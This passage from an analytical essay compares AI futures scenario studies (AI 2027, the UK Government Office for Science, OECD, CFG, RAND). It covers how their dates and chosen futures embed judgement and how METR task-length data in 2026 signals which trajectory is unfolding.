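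Even specialists can get a forecaster's dates wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as having moved from about 2027 to about 2030, but his median was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out. Their starting date is only a year off, but it matches the year in the scenario's title.

A detailed account feels likely because each event leads naturally to the next, while the probability of the whole account falls with every event added. If a scenario contains ten events, and each has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all ten happen is:

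0.9¹⁰ = 35%

AI 2027's writers are partly to blame if readers take it as a forecast, because they chose a title that looks like one. Publishing several scenarios with different outcomes, as the UK office did, makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a prediction. But AI 2027's precise dates let its writers compare it with events and estimate how far real progress lagged behind the scenario. Nobody could check the UK office's five scenarios this way, because any outcome could be described as a mix of them.

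### Judgement in the choice of futures

Scenario writers can avoid giving probabilities and still make strong judgements about what is likely. The lowest capability score in the UK study describes AI that is much better than today's, so none of its five scenarios has progress stopping. Sarma and colleagues also mostly assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they mention a long stagnation but don't develop it. The OECD gives a stall the same space as any other trajectory. A minister who read only the UK study would not learn that other experts considered a plateau plausible.

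Writers sometimes leave out a future for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. CFG dropped the case in which powerful models are freely downloadable but no large-scale misuse occurs, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This removed 128 of the 512 combinations. The choice is defensible in a tool for preparing governments for danger, but a reader could easily conclude that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

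The numbers inside a scenario also involve judgement. In the accelerating trajectory from Hobbs and colleagues, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure they call relatively arbitrary. At that rate, AI reaches the trajectory's final level around 2030. The date would be 2027 at 30%, 2034 at 3%, and 2037 with no acceleration. A forecast that relied on one of these figures would have the same problem as the original AI 2027 timelines model, whose results depended heavily on a similar guess.

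The best reply is that scenario writers usually publish their choices. CFG gives its reasons for rejecting 13 candidate drivers, so a critic can add one back and see how the scenarios change. That is much harder with a pooled date. But publishing the choices only helps readers who look at the method, and a minister will probably read only the five scenarios.

Agreement between scenario studies is also weak evidence that they have chosen the right futures, because the same people often advise several of them. The OECD team drew on discussions with the International AI Safety Report team, whose report describes almost the same four possibilities. CFG exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team, and Kokotajlo gave feedback on the RAND review.

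### Signs of which future is arriving

Planners can start with a flexible plan and adjust it if they can tell early which scenario is unfolding. The OECD's trajectories are specific enough to check. In the stalled trajectory, AI completes four-hour software tasks in 2030. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure for task length had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its study.

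Part of that jump comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the new tasks, the stalled level would be about seven hours. METR's 12-hour estimate is still higher, though its confidence interval starts at five hours. By November, models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a work week, or about 40 hours, while even the accelerating trajectory would have reached only about 20 hours. Progress could still stop at this higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau that begins after a few more fast years.

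This indicator gave a clear signal only because progress was faster than in any of the trajectories. It would normally take years to tell the trajectories apart, because after 12 months the slowing and accelerating curves differ by less than a factor of two, while the top of the confidence interval for METR's 12-hour estimate was 13 times the bottom. A government that waits for a clear signal may have little time left to act.

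Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider slow timelines: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first now looks close to happening. The second is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's 46% figure, for example, is its agents' success rate on selected tasks, not a share of all research.

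They also warn against promising an automatic response when AI passes a threshold. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They recommend treating such results as a reason to review plans.

The evidence from 2026 bears much more on some of RAND's cruxes than on others. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, which favours the scaling maximalists. But AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, so the economic sceptics have had little reason to change their minds. A government that tracked the cruxes separately could bring its safety work forward now and keep preparing its help for displaced workers, whereas a pooled date for AGI would have moved earlier without showing which plans to change.
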